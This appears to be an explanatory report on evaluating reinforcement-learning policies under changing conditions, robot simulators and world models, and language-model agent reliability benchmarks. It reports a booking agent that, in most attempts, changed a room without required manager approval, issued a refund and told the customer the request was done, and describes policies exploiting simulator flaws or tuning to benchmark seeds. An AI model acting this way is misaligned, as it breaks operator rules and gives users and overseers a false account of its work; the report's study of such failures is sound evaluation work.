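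Practice can also change within one hospital. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of sepsis tools, warns that evaluations of reinforcement learning policies may not apply to other settings or to later practice.

### Forecasting from a trend

If conditions change gradually, an evaluator can try to predict how the change will affect a policy's future performance. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called Prognosticator. It uses per-decision importance sampling to estimate how much reward the target policy would have collected in each past episode, then fits a curve to these estimates over time and extends it into the future. The evaluator doesn't have to model the cause of the change, such as tyre wear in a driving system, because the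 curve describes only its effect on the policy's value.

For example, if a policy's estimated success rates in four successive months are 80%, 78%, 76% and 74%, the average is 77%. A straight line through the four estimates gives 72% for the fifth month. This forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates:

−0.5 × 80 + 0 × 78 + 0.5 × 76 + 1 × 74 = 72

The first month has a negative weight, so a worse result in that month would raise the forecast by making the decline look less steep. When Chandak and colleagues used the forecast to train policies, they similarly noticed that minimising performance on some past episodes sometimes helped. A developer choosing among many policies can therefore also be misled by chance in this way, because a policy can get a high forecast from unluckily low early estimates.

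Forecasts are also noisier than averages. If the four monthly estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 4 points, the standard error is 2 points for their average and 4.9 points for the forecast. The forecast's real uncertainty is larger, because the trend may not continue.

Chandak and colleagues designed the method for dynamics and rewards that change smoothly for reasons unrelated to the agent's past actions. The change would not be smooth if a new drug replaced an old one overnight, and it would depend on the agent's actions if customers grew tired of its messages. On three simulated problems, the method handled change better than two methods that adapt only after conditions have changed. But it gives a best guess about the future, with no safety margin in case a trend gets steeper.

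### Forecasting from patterns that repeat

Some changes come and go, such as the different songs people want on weekdays and at weekends, and a straight line describes them poorly. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses such patterns to estimate the future value of policies that make one decision per episode. The evaluator divides time into types, such as days of the week or seasons, and relies mainly on past decisions made during the same type of time as the future date.

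If a music service has 7,000 logged decisions, of which 2,000 come from weekends, an estimate for next Saturday would use the weekend decisions and give each an extra weight of 7,000/2,000 = 3.5. Each logged decision contributes

m × w × [r − f(x, t, a)] + f(x, t′, π(x))

Here m is 3.5 for a weekend decision and zero for any other, w is the usual importance weight, and r is the reward. The regression f predicts the reward from the user's features x, the time and the action. The formula evaluates f at the time of the logged decision, t, and at the future time, t′. This is doubly robust estimation with the extra factor m. The regression has to adjust for differences between past weekends and the coming one, and any difference it misses becomes bias.

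Finer divisions of time reduce this bias but leave fewer decisions in each group. Shimizu and colleagues choose the division with the smallest sum of estimated squared bias and estimated variance. To estimate the bias, they compare each result with the one from the finest division. That comparison can be unreliable in small datasets, where the finest division gives the noisiest estimate.

The researchers first tested the method on synthetic data with 1,000 decisions from one year, whose eight seasons repeated the next year. The method's estimates followed the policy's true value from season to season, while Prognosticator's were sometimes far off. When the seasons accounted for a fifth or less of the expected reward, all the methods performed about equally well.

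The second test used recommendations from the video app Kuaishou. The researchers trained policies on one month of logs from 2020 and estimated how they would do in the following month. The reward for each video was the time a user spent watching it, divided by the video's length.

| Training method | Mean estimated reward in the next month | Standard deviation over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating patterns, tuned division of time | 1.67 | 0.63 |
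| Repeating patterns, days of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Regression that ignores time | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust, ignoring time | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Importance sampling, ignoring time | 1.02 | 0.70 |

Shimizu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for their method, but the results vary a lot between runs. The best method beats the simple regression by 0.19, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.22 if the runs were independent. The rewards are also off-policy estimates, because nobody ran the learned policies on real users.

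Like the trend method, this one gives a best guess without a safety margin. It assumes the future will repeat the past in some recognisable way. One month of logs is enough to detect a weekly pattern but not an annual one, and neither pattern can be used to predict the effect of an event that has never happened before.

### The worst value over plausible conditions

An evaluator who can't predict the new conditions may be able to list those that are plausible. If U is the set of plausible environments and V_e(π) is the policy's value in environment e, the worst-case value is

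V_worst(π) = the smallest V_e(π) for any e in U

This approach can cover any of the four kinds of change if the evaluator includes them in the set. It doesn't require a probability for each environment, but the result depends heavily on which environments the set contains. The table applies the approach to the policy that succeeds in 90% of common cases and 50% of hard ones, and each row adds one more possible change.

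| Conditions that the evaluator allows | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|
| The tested mix, with 10% hard cases | 86% |
| Up to 40% hard cases | 74% |
| Success up to 5 points lower in common cases and 15 points lower in hard ones | 65% |
| Up to 10% of cases of a type never tested | 58.5% |

The last figure is what the policy would achieve if everything went wrong at once and it failed in every untested case. If the set includes all the conditions that can occur, the policy will do at least this well. But a team that required a guaranteed 80% would reject a policy that may well achieve 86%.

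A worst-case criterion can also change which policy looks best. A more cautious policy might succeed in 80% of common cases and 70% of hard ones. Its success rate would be 79% if 10% of cases were hard and 76% if 40% were, which beats the other policy's worst case of 74%. Choosing it would gain two percentage points if the hard share rose to 40% and lose seven if it stayed at 10%. The two policies perform equally well when a third of cases are hard, so the choice depends on whether the hard share is likely to exceed that.

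The bound becomes more pessimistic in long episodes if it allows the worst conditions at every step. Suppose a patient's treatment involves 13 decisions, each followed by a 1% chance of a complication, which could rise to 2% under bad conditions. The chance of no complication is 87.8% if conditions stay normal, 86.9% if they are bad at one step and 76.9% if they are bad throughout. An evaluator who knows that bad conditions never last long can use this to get a less pessimistic bound.

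Theorists also often judge learning algorithms by their worst case. They calculate a limit on how much reward an algorithm could lose, compared with the best policy, in the least favourable environment of some class. Gazi and colleagues consider these limits "often overly conservative" for real applications. The same criticism applies to judging a fixed policy by its worst case if the set of environments includes many that nobody expects to meet. Past variation is a more useful starting point for choosing the set. A hospital whose share of severe cases has stayed between 8% and 15% for ten years would need a specific reason to plan for 40%.

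### Performance as a time series

Another option is to report how performance changes over time instead of a single average. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, describe three hypothetical agents with the same average return of 10. One agent's returns stay level as conditions get worse, while another starts highest and ends lowest. Someone choosing an agent to use for years would want to know about this difference, which the average doesn't show.

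The first of their two procedures applies when the experimenter can control the shift. The agent runs normally for the first half of the test and under changed conditions for the second half, while a copy with the same random seed runs without the change. The effect of the shift is the change in the agent's performance minus the change in the copy's. If the agent's score fell from 20 to 12 and the copy's from 20 to 19, the shift would have lowered the score by 7 points. In a deterministic simulator, the copy shows exactly what would have happened without the shift. Outside a simulator, nobody can rerun the same week, so an evaluator would have to compare similar sites and assume that, without the shift, they would have changed in the same way.

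If the experimenter can't control when conditions change, the second procedure fits a trend to the observed scores and forecasts the next 100 episodes. It uses a damped trend, in which each further step adds a smaller change than the one before. With a damping factor d, the forecast h steps ahead is

current level + (d + d² + … + d^h) × current slope

With d = 0.9, the sum in brackets approaches 9, so the forecast for a policy that is losing one point per episode would level off nine points below its present score. Such a forecast may be reasonable when users are getting used to a new product, but it would be too optimistic when a machine part is wearing out faster and faster.

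The procedure compares agents conservatively. Each forecast gets a 99% prediction interval, because 95% intervals from this method may be too narrow, and one agent counts as significantly better only if the intervals don't overlap. For two independent forecasts with equally wide intervals, this requires a difference of about 3.6 standard errors, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test at the 5% level. The procedure will therefore miss many real differences. Its strictness protects only against random variation around the trend, not against a new kind of shift.

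The researchers tested agents trained with two common algorithms, A2C and PPO, on Atari games. To create the shift, they made small changes to the game's images, calculated to mislead the agent. When the changes lasted throughout the second half, the PPO agents generally did as badly as the A2C agents or worse. When the changes came and went at random, PPO had the higher forecast, though the difference was significant only in Pong. The researchers suggest that PPO recovered better between attacks. Which agent was more robust therefore depended on how long the disturbance lasted, and a test with only one pattern would not have shown this.

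### When the policy changes its surroundings

The methods for trends and repeating patterns assume that change comes from outside, but a policy can also cause it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls change from outside "passive" and change that results from interaction with the system "active". Real systems often have both.

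Health reminders that work at first but later put people off are an example of active change. People might act on half of their messages if they receive one a week. If they receive two, the share might start at half but shrink by a tenth of its value each week. Sending two messages would then produce one response per person in the first week, twice as many as sending one. By the eighth week it would produce 0.48, slightly fewer than the 0.5 from sending one, and the gap would keep growing. A four-week trial would therefore favour sending two messages, even though that policy does worse in the long run.

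Logs from the old policy can help only if something about the change stays constant. Chandak and colleagues assume that any change in conditions follows a fixed rule. In the example, the rule would be that a second message always reduces the next week's response by a tenth. If past users received different numbers of messages, an evaluator could estimate that effect and apply it to a new policy. The researchers' method, OPEN, estimates how a policy's performance changes from one period to the next and uses this to predict future performance. They report promising results in several domains modelled on real applications.

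The assumption is weaker than requiring constant conditions, but it can still fail. Someone who has ignored messages for weeks may suddenly block them all, and the logs would contain no such case if the old policy never annoyed anyone that much. Competitors are even harder to predict, because they can change their strategy once they understand the policy. For example, a rival may follow every price cut for a year and then stop.

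### Why a small trial may not predict full release

A trial with randomly chosen users shows what happens when only some people use the policy. It may not show what happens when everyone does, even if the trial is large enough to give a precise result.

Suppose 1,000 drivers take a main road that always takes 30 minutes. A side road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 20 cars on it. A navigation policy that sends all its users down the side road is tested on ten drivers. Their trip takes 10.5 minutes, so the trial correctly shows that the policy saves them 19.5 minutes. The benefit shrinks as more drivers use the policy, and disappears at 400. If all 1,000 drivers used it, the trip would take 60 minutes, twice as long as before.

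Repeating the ten-driver trial on a hundred different days would only confirm the 19.5 minutes. The same problem can arise with any shared resource. A hospital policy that orders more scans may help the few patients in a trial but create a queue when every ward uses it. And a competitor may ignore a discount in one shop but respond if the whole chain offers it.

Fujimoto and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simulated power system controlled by five cooperating agents. They replaced some of the agents with others that had trained in a different group and performed about equally well there. Replacing one or two made little difference, but replacing three sharply reduced the group's performance. Tests with only one or two replacements would not have revealed this drop. A single untrained replacement did more damage than three trained ones.

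Trials can reveal such effects if they vary the share of people who use the policy. A company could release it to 10% of drivers in some towns, 50% in others and everyone in a third group, then compare the towns' overall results. This requires much more data, because the towns are the independent units. A trial with 100,000 drivers in 12 towns has only 12 independent units, four at each level of use. It also won't capture reactions that depend on a national release, such as a competitor's new product.

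### How each redesign ages the evidence

Some policies can stay in use without updates. Gazi and colleagues mention an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its opponents varied, but the controls, goal and physics stayed the same. They contrast this with systems that work with people, where developers repeatedly deploy a learning system, analyse its data and redesign it.

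HeartSteps, the physical-activity app, has been deployed four times. The first deployment was for sedentary adults in the US Midwest, the second and third were for adults with moderately raised blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth was for adults with obesity in the Southwest. Between deployments, the team also removed suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and changed the outcome it wanted to improve.

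These changes affect the old evidence differently. Removing a type of suggestion does little harm, since the logs still record how people responded to the others. If the team adds a type, the evaluator has no data about it. If a policy uses a new sensor, the evaluator can't run it on old records that lack the sensor's readings. The evaluator can calculate a new outcome from the old data only if the team recorded the necessary information. For a new population, the evaluator can reweight the old participants if they include enough people like the new ones, but still has to assume that similar people respond in the same way.

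The HeartSteps team planned for later evaluations from the start. In the first deployment, the software decided at random whether to send a suggestion, with a 60% chance of sending one. The second deployment used a learning algorithm whose initial settings were based on data from the first. The team kept the probability of each action away from 0 and 1, so that the new logs would contain both choices in similar situations. This also limits how large any decision's importance weight can become, though Gazi and colleagues note that it probably reduced the short-term benefit to participants.

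Learning during deployment makes the results harder to interpret. If the algorithm combines data from all users, one person's response affects which suggestions the others receive, so the users' outcomes are not independent and ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow. Gazi and colleagues also cite work in which the same algorithm, run repeatedly in the same environment, ended up with different action probabilities because its model of the reward was too simple. Repeating a deployment might therefore produce a different policy even under the same conditions.

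In a clinical trial, the team usually has to fix the whole learning system in advance, because changing it partway through would invalidate the results. The team can keep an old design while conditions change, or adopt a new one for which it has less evidence. Combining old and new data doesn't necessarily solve this. If 1,000 old episodes had a success rate of 86% and 50 new ones had 74%, the pooled rate is 85.4%, which almost completely hides the decline. The new episodes alone give a much less biased estimate of the current rate, but its standard error is about six percentage points.

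## Simulators and learned models as substitutes for the world

A team that redesigns its policy every few months can rarely run hundreds of real trials of each version, but it can run thousands in a simulator under controlled conditions. It then has to show that simulator results predict real-world results for the policies it wants to compare. Frost and colleagues didn't have to show this in their diabetes study because they used the simulator itself as the ground truth, but someone buying a robot needs to know what will happen on the real robot.

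Researchers validate a simulator by running the same policies in the simulator and in the real world, then comparing the results. This comparison can support three different claims. The first is that the simulated success rate is close to the real rate, which a buyer needs to know when deciding whether a policy is good enough. The second is that the simulator ranks policies correctly, which is enough for a developer choosing between versions. The third is that policies fail in the same ways and under the same conditions in both settings, which matters to anyone who wants to fix a policy or set limits on its use.

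### Right order, wrong rates

The table shows made-up results for three policies in two simulators.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 55% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 85% | 35% |

Simulator 1 ranks the policies correctly, but its success rates are all at least 35 percentage points too high. A warehouse operator who requires 90% success and relies on this simulator would accept policy A, which actually fails four times in ten. Simulator 2's success rates are all within 10 points of the real ones, but a developer who relied on them would wrongly pick B over A.

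Researchers measure such differences in several ways. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses *mean bias error* for surgical robots, which is the average of the simulated rate minus the real rate. The mean bias error is +40 points for Simulator 1 and zero for Simulator 2, whose errors cancel. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 40 points for Simulator 1 and 6.7 points for Simulator 2.

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the real and simulated rates divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, which can be far from the line where the two rates are equal. Simulator 1 therefore has a correlation of 1, while the more accurate Simulator 2 has 0.76. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks and gives 1 for Simulator 1 and 0.5 for Simulator 2.

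Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out weaknesses in both correlations. If the policies have similar real success rates, a little noise can change the Pearson correlation a lot. Spearman correlation treats a swap between two nearly equal policies the same as a swap between a good one and a bad one. They proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

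MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

N is the number of policies and R is the real success rate. For each policy i, the maximum covers the policies j that the simulator ranks incorrectly relative to i, and it is zero if there are none. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so its MMRV is (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.7 points, usually written as 0.067. Simulator 1 has an MMRV of zero, the best possible value.

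All these measures are unreliable when they are based on few policies. A random ranking is correct one time in six with three policies and one time in 24 with four. *H2RBench* (2026) compares only four methods per task, so it pools 16 method–task pairs to calculate its correlations. Pooling makes the correlations more stable, but they also reflect how difficult the tasks are. Suppose two policies succeed in the real world 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. If a simulator swaps their rates on both tasks, the pooled correlation is still 0.96. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for each task, which would reveal the swap.

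### Physics simulators checked against real robots

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real data. They wanted the scenes to be realistic enough to rank policies, without copying every physical detail. They replayed the real robot's recorded actions in simulation and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the recorded path. They also placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

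SIMPLER had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 with real results and an MMRV of 0.056 for six versions of robot policies on three groups of tasks. Ranking the same six by how well they predicted actions in held-out demonstrations gave a much worse MMRV of 0.375. The whole study covered two types of robot and about 1,500 evaluation episodes.

SIMPLER's success rates were less accurate than its rankings. In a test with three policies opening and closing drawers, the average gap between real and simulated success was 27 points without the visual corrections and 14 points with all of them. Partial corrections could make the ranking worse. Matching the background and the drawer but not the arm raised MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142, while matching all three lowered it to 0.050. But with only three policies, swapping one pair in the ranking can cause a change that large.

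The researchers also tested a prediction from the simulator on the real arm. In simulation, one policy never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions, while another policy was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, the first policy was again more sensitive than the second. This supports the claim that the simulator reproduces real-world failures, at least for this kind of visual change.

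A simulator validated on some policies may not predict real results for others, because policies differ in how much the simulator's remaining errors affect them. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER sometimes matched real results well, but one policy that did very poorly in simulation at putting an eggplant in a sink often succeeded on the real robot.

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) validated NVIDIA's simulation benchmark of the same name by running four policies ten times each on 120 simulated tasks, or 1,200 runs per policy. The success rates were 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4%. The researchers compared these rates with the policies' Elo scores from RoboArena, which are based on real-world pairwise comparisons.

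The two rankings were identical (Spearman correlation 1.00). The Pearson correlation was 0.68, but with four policies the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.81 to 0.99. Elo scores are not success rates, so this comparison can't show whether RoboLab's rates are accurate. The researchers left a task-by-task comparison for future work.

X2Real is a benchmark with 44 simulated tasks. In its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the robotics company X Square Robot compared real and simulated results on eight tasks for one policy, which it had trained without any simulated data.

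| Tasks | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of progress scores |
|---|---|---|
| Five general tasks | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| All eight, including three precision tasks | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The report's headline figure, 0.84, shows that the simulator was fairly good at identifying which tasks would be hard for this policy. Readers will use the benchmark's results to rank policies, but the figure provides no evidence about whether the simulator ranks them correctly, because there was only one policy.

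The individual runs also show why agreement on success rates isn't enough. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but it picked up the real spoon on the first try and typically needed many attempts in the simulator. It placed glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real runs and none of the simulated ones. In the simulator, a failed placement could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy couldn't recover.

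### Evaluators that generate video

Building a physics simulator takes a lot of work for each new scene. Researchers can instead use a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. To evaluate a policy, the researcher gives the world model a starting image. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, and the policy uses those images to choose its next action. A person or another model then judges from the finished video whether the robot succeeded. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) surveys the growing number of studies that use this approach.

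Several papers report close agreement with real robots. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, based on 20 real runs and 50 generated runs of each policy. For a policy with a 50% success rate, the rate measured from 20 real runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The highest correlation, 0.983 with an MMRV of 0.002, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies in 90 matched sessions each. But its world model received the policy's whole sequence of actions for each session, so the policy never had to react to generated images. The result shows that the model could predict the results of known actions, but it is weaker evidence about a new policy that has to choose its actions from the generated video. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) warns that when a policy does so,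 small errors in position or contact can build up and change the outcome.

World models are least reliable for actions unlike those in their training data. A model trained mainly on successful attempts has few examples of slipped grasps to learn from, so it may generate a success when the policy makes a mistake. Fitted Q-evaluation had a similar problem when Deng and colleagues used it on a policy that moved the robot at random. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) claims that its model handles entirely new action sequences, but supports this with example videos rather than an error rate.

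*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how often an earlier world model, Ctrl-World, generated false successes. People judged the videos it generated for 240 episodes from a physics simulator. Ctrl-World showed the robot succeeding in 26 episodes that had failed in the simulator, and only 76% of its predicted successes were correct. The overall success rate it predicted was 5.4 percentage points too high. These figures imply that Ctrl-World also showed 13 successes in the simulator as failures, so 39 of the 240 outcomes were wrong, but many of the errors cancelled in the average.

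The judge can add its own errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its automated judge was more lenient than people. An automated judge sometimes gave high scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models reproduce the ways policies fail. Their main experiment compared seven world models with a physics simulator, using five policies, 20 tasks and 50 reference runs of each policy on each task. They also ran the policies in the simulator a second time to see how much results vary by chance. Experts labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong.

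| Correlation across policies | Best world model for success rates | Simulator run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Stage at which policies failed | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The model that best predicted which policies would succeed gave almost no information about where they would fail. Some errors were large. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. One world model predicted 6% and 46%, so a developer who relied on it would have tried to improve placing rather than grasping.

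The success-rate correlations were also much lower than those in the other studies, and for two of the seven models they were negative. Part of the difference may be because three of the five policies were versions of the same model trained on different amounts of data, and because Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations within each task, so correctly predicting which tasks were easy did not raise a model's score.

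They also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in which the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then confirmed the differences with new runs. In 95% of comparisons, the world models underestimated the size of the change. For example, one policy's success rate at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to zero when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two a drop of only 20 points. Someone using these models to set safe operating limits would have set the limits too wide.

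### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

An evaluator can also use a simulator without assuming that it is accurate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* introduced SureSim, a method that uses a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. The evaluator draws a large set of situations, builds a simulated copy of each and runs the policy in every copy. The evaluator also runs the policy on the real robot in a random subset of the situations. The evaluator then uses the average difference between real and simulated scores in that subset to correct the simulated average, as in prediction-powered inference.

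The result is a confidence interval for real performance that is valid even when the sample is small and the simulator is inaccurate. The method requires scores within known limits, situations drawn independently from the population of interest, and a random choice of which situations to test in the real world. If the evaluator runs real trials only in easy situations, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones.

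The experiments met these conditions only approximately. The researchers had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They took the additional simulated objects from a separate collection, keeping those similar in type and shape. In one test, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the additional ones. If the additional objects really were harder, the method would underestimate performance on the paired objects, and its guarantee would not apply.

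The researchers tested two policies on picking up and placing objects, with 60 paired evaluations for each. For the first policy, each evaluation was an average of five real runs with one object. The table shows how many fewer real evaluations were needed to get an equally narrow 90% interval than with real results alone.

| Test | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real evaluations saved |
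|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The two variance columns explain the savings. The correction is estimated from 60 differences, however many simulations are run, and the interval narrows only if these differences vary less than the real scores. In the first test, the interval's width fell from 0.187 to 0.16. In the second, the researchers reused objects to extend the simulations to 50,000, but the interval had stopped narrowing by about 5,000.

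In the last test, the simulator's average score of 0.93 was close to the real average of 0.98, but using the simulator saved no real trials. The real robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator didn't predict the few occasions when the robot did worse, so subtracting the simulated scores added noise.

Matching simulated and real results on individual trials is hard, because small differences in lighting or position can change the outcome even between repeats of the same real trial. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging, for each real trial, many simulated runs from slightly different starting positions. A new policy needs its own paired trials, just as it needs its own labels for an automatic scorer.

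### Policies that exploit the simulator

Evaluating a policy in a simulator is riskier if the policy was also trained there. Suppose the simulated objects are less slippery than real ones. A policy trained in the simulator may learn a light grip that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation but only 40% of the time on the real robot. A policy trained on real data grips firmly and succeeds 80% of the time in both. The simulator ranks the worse policy first, and more simulated trials won't reveal the mistake, because the friction error that led the policy to learn a light grip also makes that grip succeed in the test.

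Li and colleagues cite a warning by Kadian and colleagues that navigation policies trained in simulation may exploit the simulator's imperfections. X Square Robot adds that developers can tune a policy to a benchmark's particular scenes, or even its random seeds, without making it better at the task.

A common response is to keep training and evaluation separate. Yang and colleagues evaluated only policies trained on real data, which could not have learned RoboLab's errors. X Square Robot trained policies on simulated demonstrations recorded in a standardised green-screen setting and tested them in scenes with different objects, lighting and layouts. The best policy succeeded in 53.9% of runs under conditions like those in training, but in 34.3% under new ones.

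This kind of separation makes scenes harder to memorise, but the training and test scenes in X2Real share simulation software, so an error in how it models friction can appear in both. The company's comparison with a real robot doesn't rule out this problem, because it used a policy trained without simulated data, while the policies in the benchmark's main results were trained on simulated demonstrations.

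Testing in a second, independently built simulator can expose a policy that relies on the errors of the first. For example, a simulator with more slippery objects would reveal a weak grip. But two simulators may share a simplification, such as treating soft objects as rigid, so some real trials are still necessary.

A few real trials can reveal a large error in a simulator's estimate. If the simulator gives a success rate of 95% but the policy succeeds in only four of ten real trials, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because a policy with a true success rate of 95% would do that badly in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of ten. Smaller errors are much harder to detect, since a policy with that true rate would still succeed eight times or fewer in about 9% of sets. *AutoEval* makes it easier to run more real trials by having the robot reset the scene and judge the outcome automatically,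 which cut the human time needed by more than 99%.

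## Language-model agents in tests and in use

A simulator can match an agent's real setting more closely when that setting is also software. A copy of a hotel's booking system can respond to commands just as the real one does, and an evaluator can reset it in seconds. Language-model agents work in such settings. A language model, often trained partly by reinforcement learning, reads a request, uses software tools or websites to carry it out, and reports back. Running many quick trials removes much of the noise that limits robot evaluations, but it doesn't guarantee that the scoring is right or that the agent will behave the same way in use.

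### A booking agent as a policy

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes office tasks in the same terms as the sepsis problem. It introduces ThinkingBox, a test environment with 507 tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, from five lines of business. The state includes the company's databases and whatever the customer knows but hasn't yet mentioned. The agent sees only the conversation, the company's rules and the results of its own tool calls, so the environment is partially observable. Each action is a message, a tool call or a decision to stop. The reward at the end is 1 if the outcome passes every check and 0 otherwise.

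A Microsoft post about the project, *ThinkingBox* (2026), describes a traveller who asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company rules allow only after a manager approves. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller it was done. Someone who read only the conversation would probably have counted these attempts as successes.

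The databases in ThinkingBox are real software, but another language model plays the customer. This simulated customer cooperates and never changes its goal, unlike many real customers. Li and colleagues used two model judges to check 19,390 of its replies for statements that the task didn't support, and two people reviewed 120 of those replies. The reviewers usually agreed with the judges about supported replies, but much less often about unsupported ones, so it is unclear how often the simulated customer misleads the agent.

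### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of tasks on average. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent B always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Two measures separate them. If p is the chance of success on a given task, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

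| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% chance on every task | 90% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| B: always the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A programmer who can test eight drafts of a program and keep one that works would prefer A. A company that handles the same kinds of requests every day may prefer B, because it can find out which requests B fails on and give those to staff, whereas A could fail on any request.

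*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, to evaluate customer-service agents. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. This is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 15 successes in 20 attempts, pass^8 is 5.1%. Raising the observed 75% to the eighth power would give 10.0%, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average, because chance overestimates of the success rate raise the result more than equal underestimates lower it.

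In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. The gap is still large in newer models. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every ThinkingBox task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of tasks at least once and 10.9% all 20 times.

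Claude Opus 5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, which makes it more like Agent B than Agent A. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row, far fewer than it did.

Repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Each model in Li and colleagues' evaluation made 10,140 attempts, but they report a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, which is what about 610 independent attempts would give.

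The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69% in retail and 8% in car insurance. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score but succeeded in 50% of attempts at hotel and travel bookings, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4, so a hotel chain that picked a model by its overall score could easily choose the wrong one.

### Princeton's reliability evaluation

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to measure dependability separately from average success. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the τ-bench tasks, agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran every task five times, and also tested each agent with reworded instructions, altered tool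 formats, and tool failures injected at a rate of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its result.

Their twelve measures fall under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For a task with an observed success rate p̂, outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36. The researchers corrected this measure after readers pointed out that the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

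With only five attempts, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents. A coin toss has a true consistency of zero, but five tosses can't split evenly, and their average score is 0.2. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency currently ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across 15 agents. An agent can score high without being useful. The least accurate one succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 because it usually fails the same tasks.

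Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal rate, capped at 1. With faulty tools, 11 of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their normal success rate. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, which the researchers found counterintuitive. Robustness to rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes. However, the injected faults were only a sample of what can go wrong in real software, and a harder set might have revealed larger differences between the agents.

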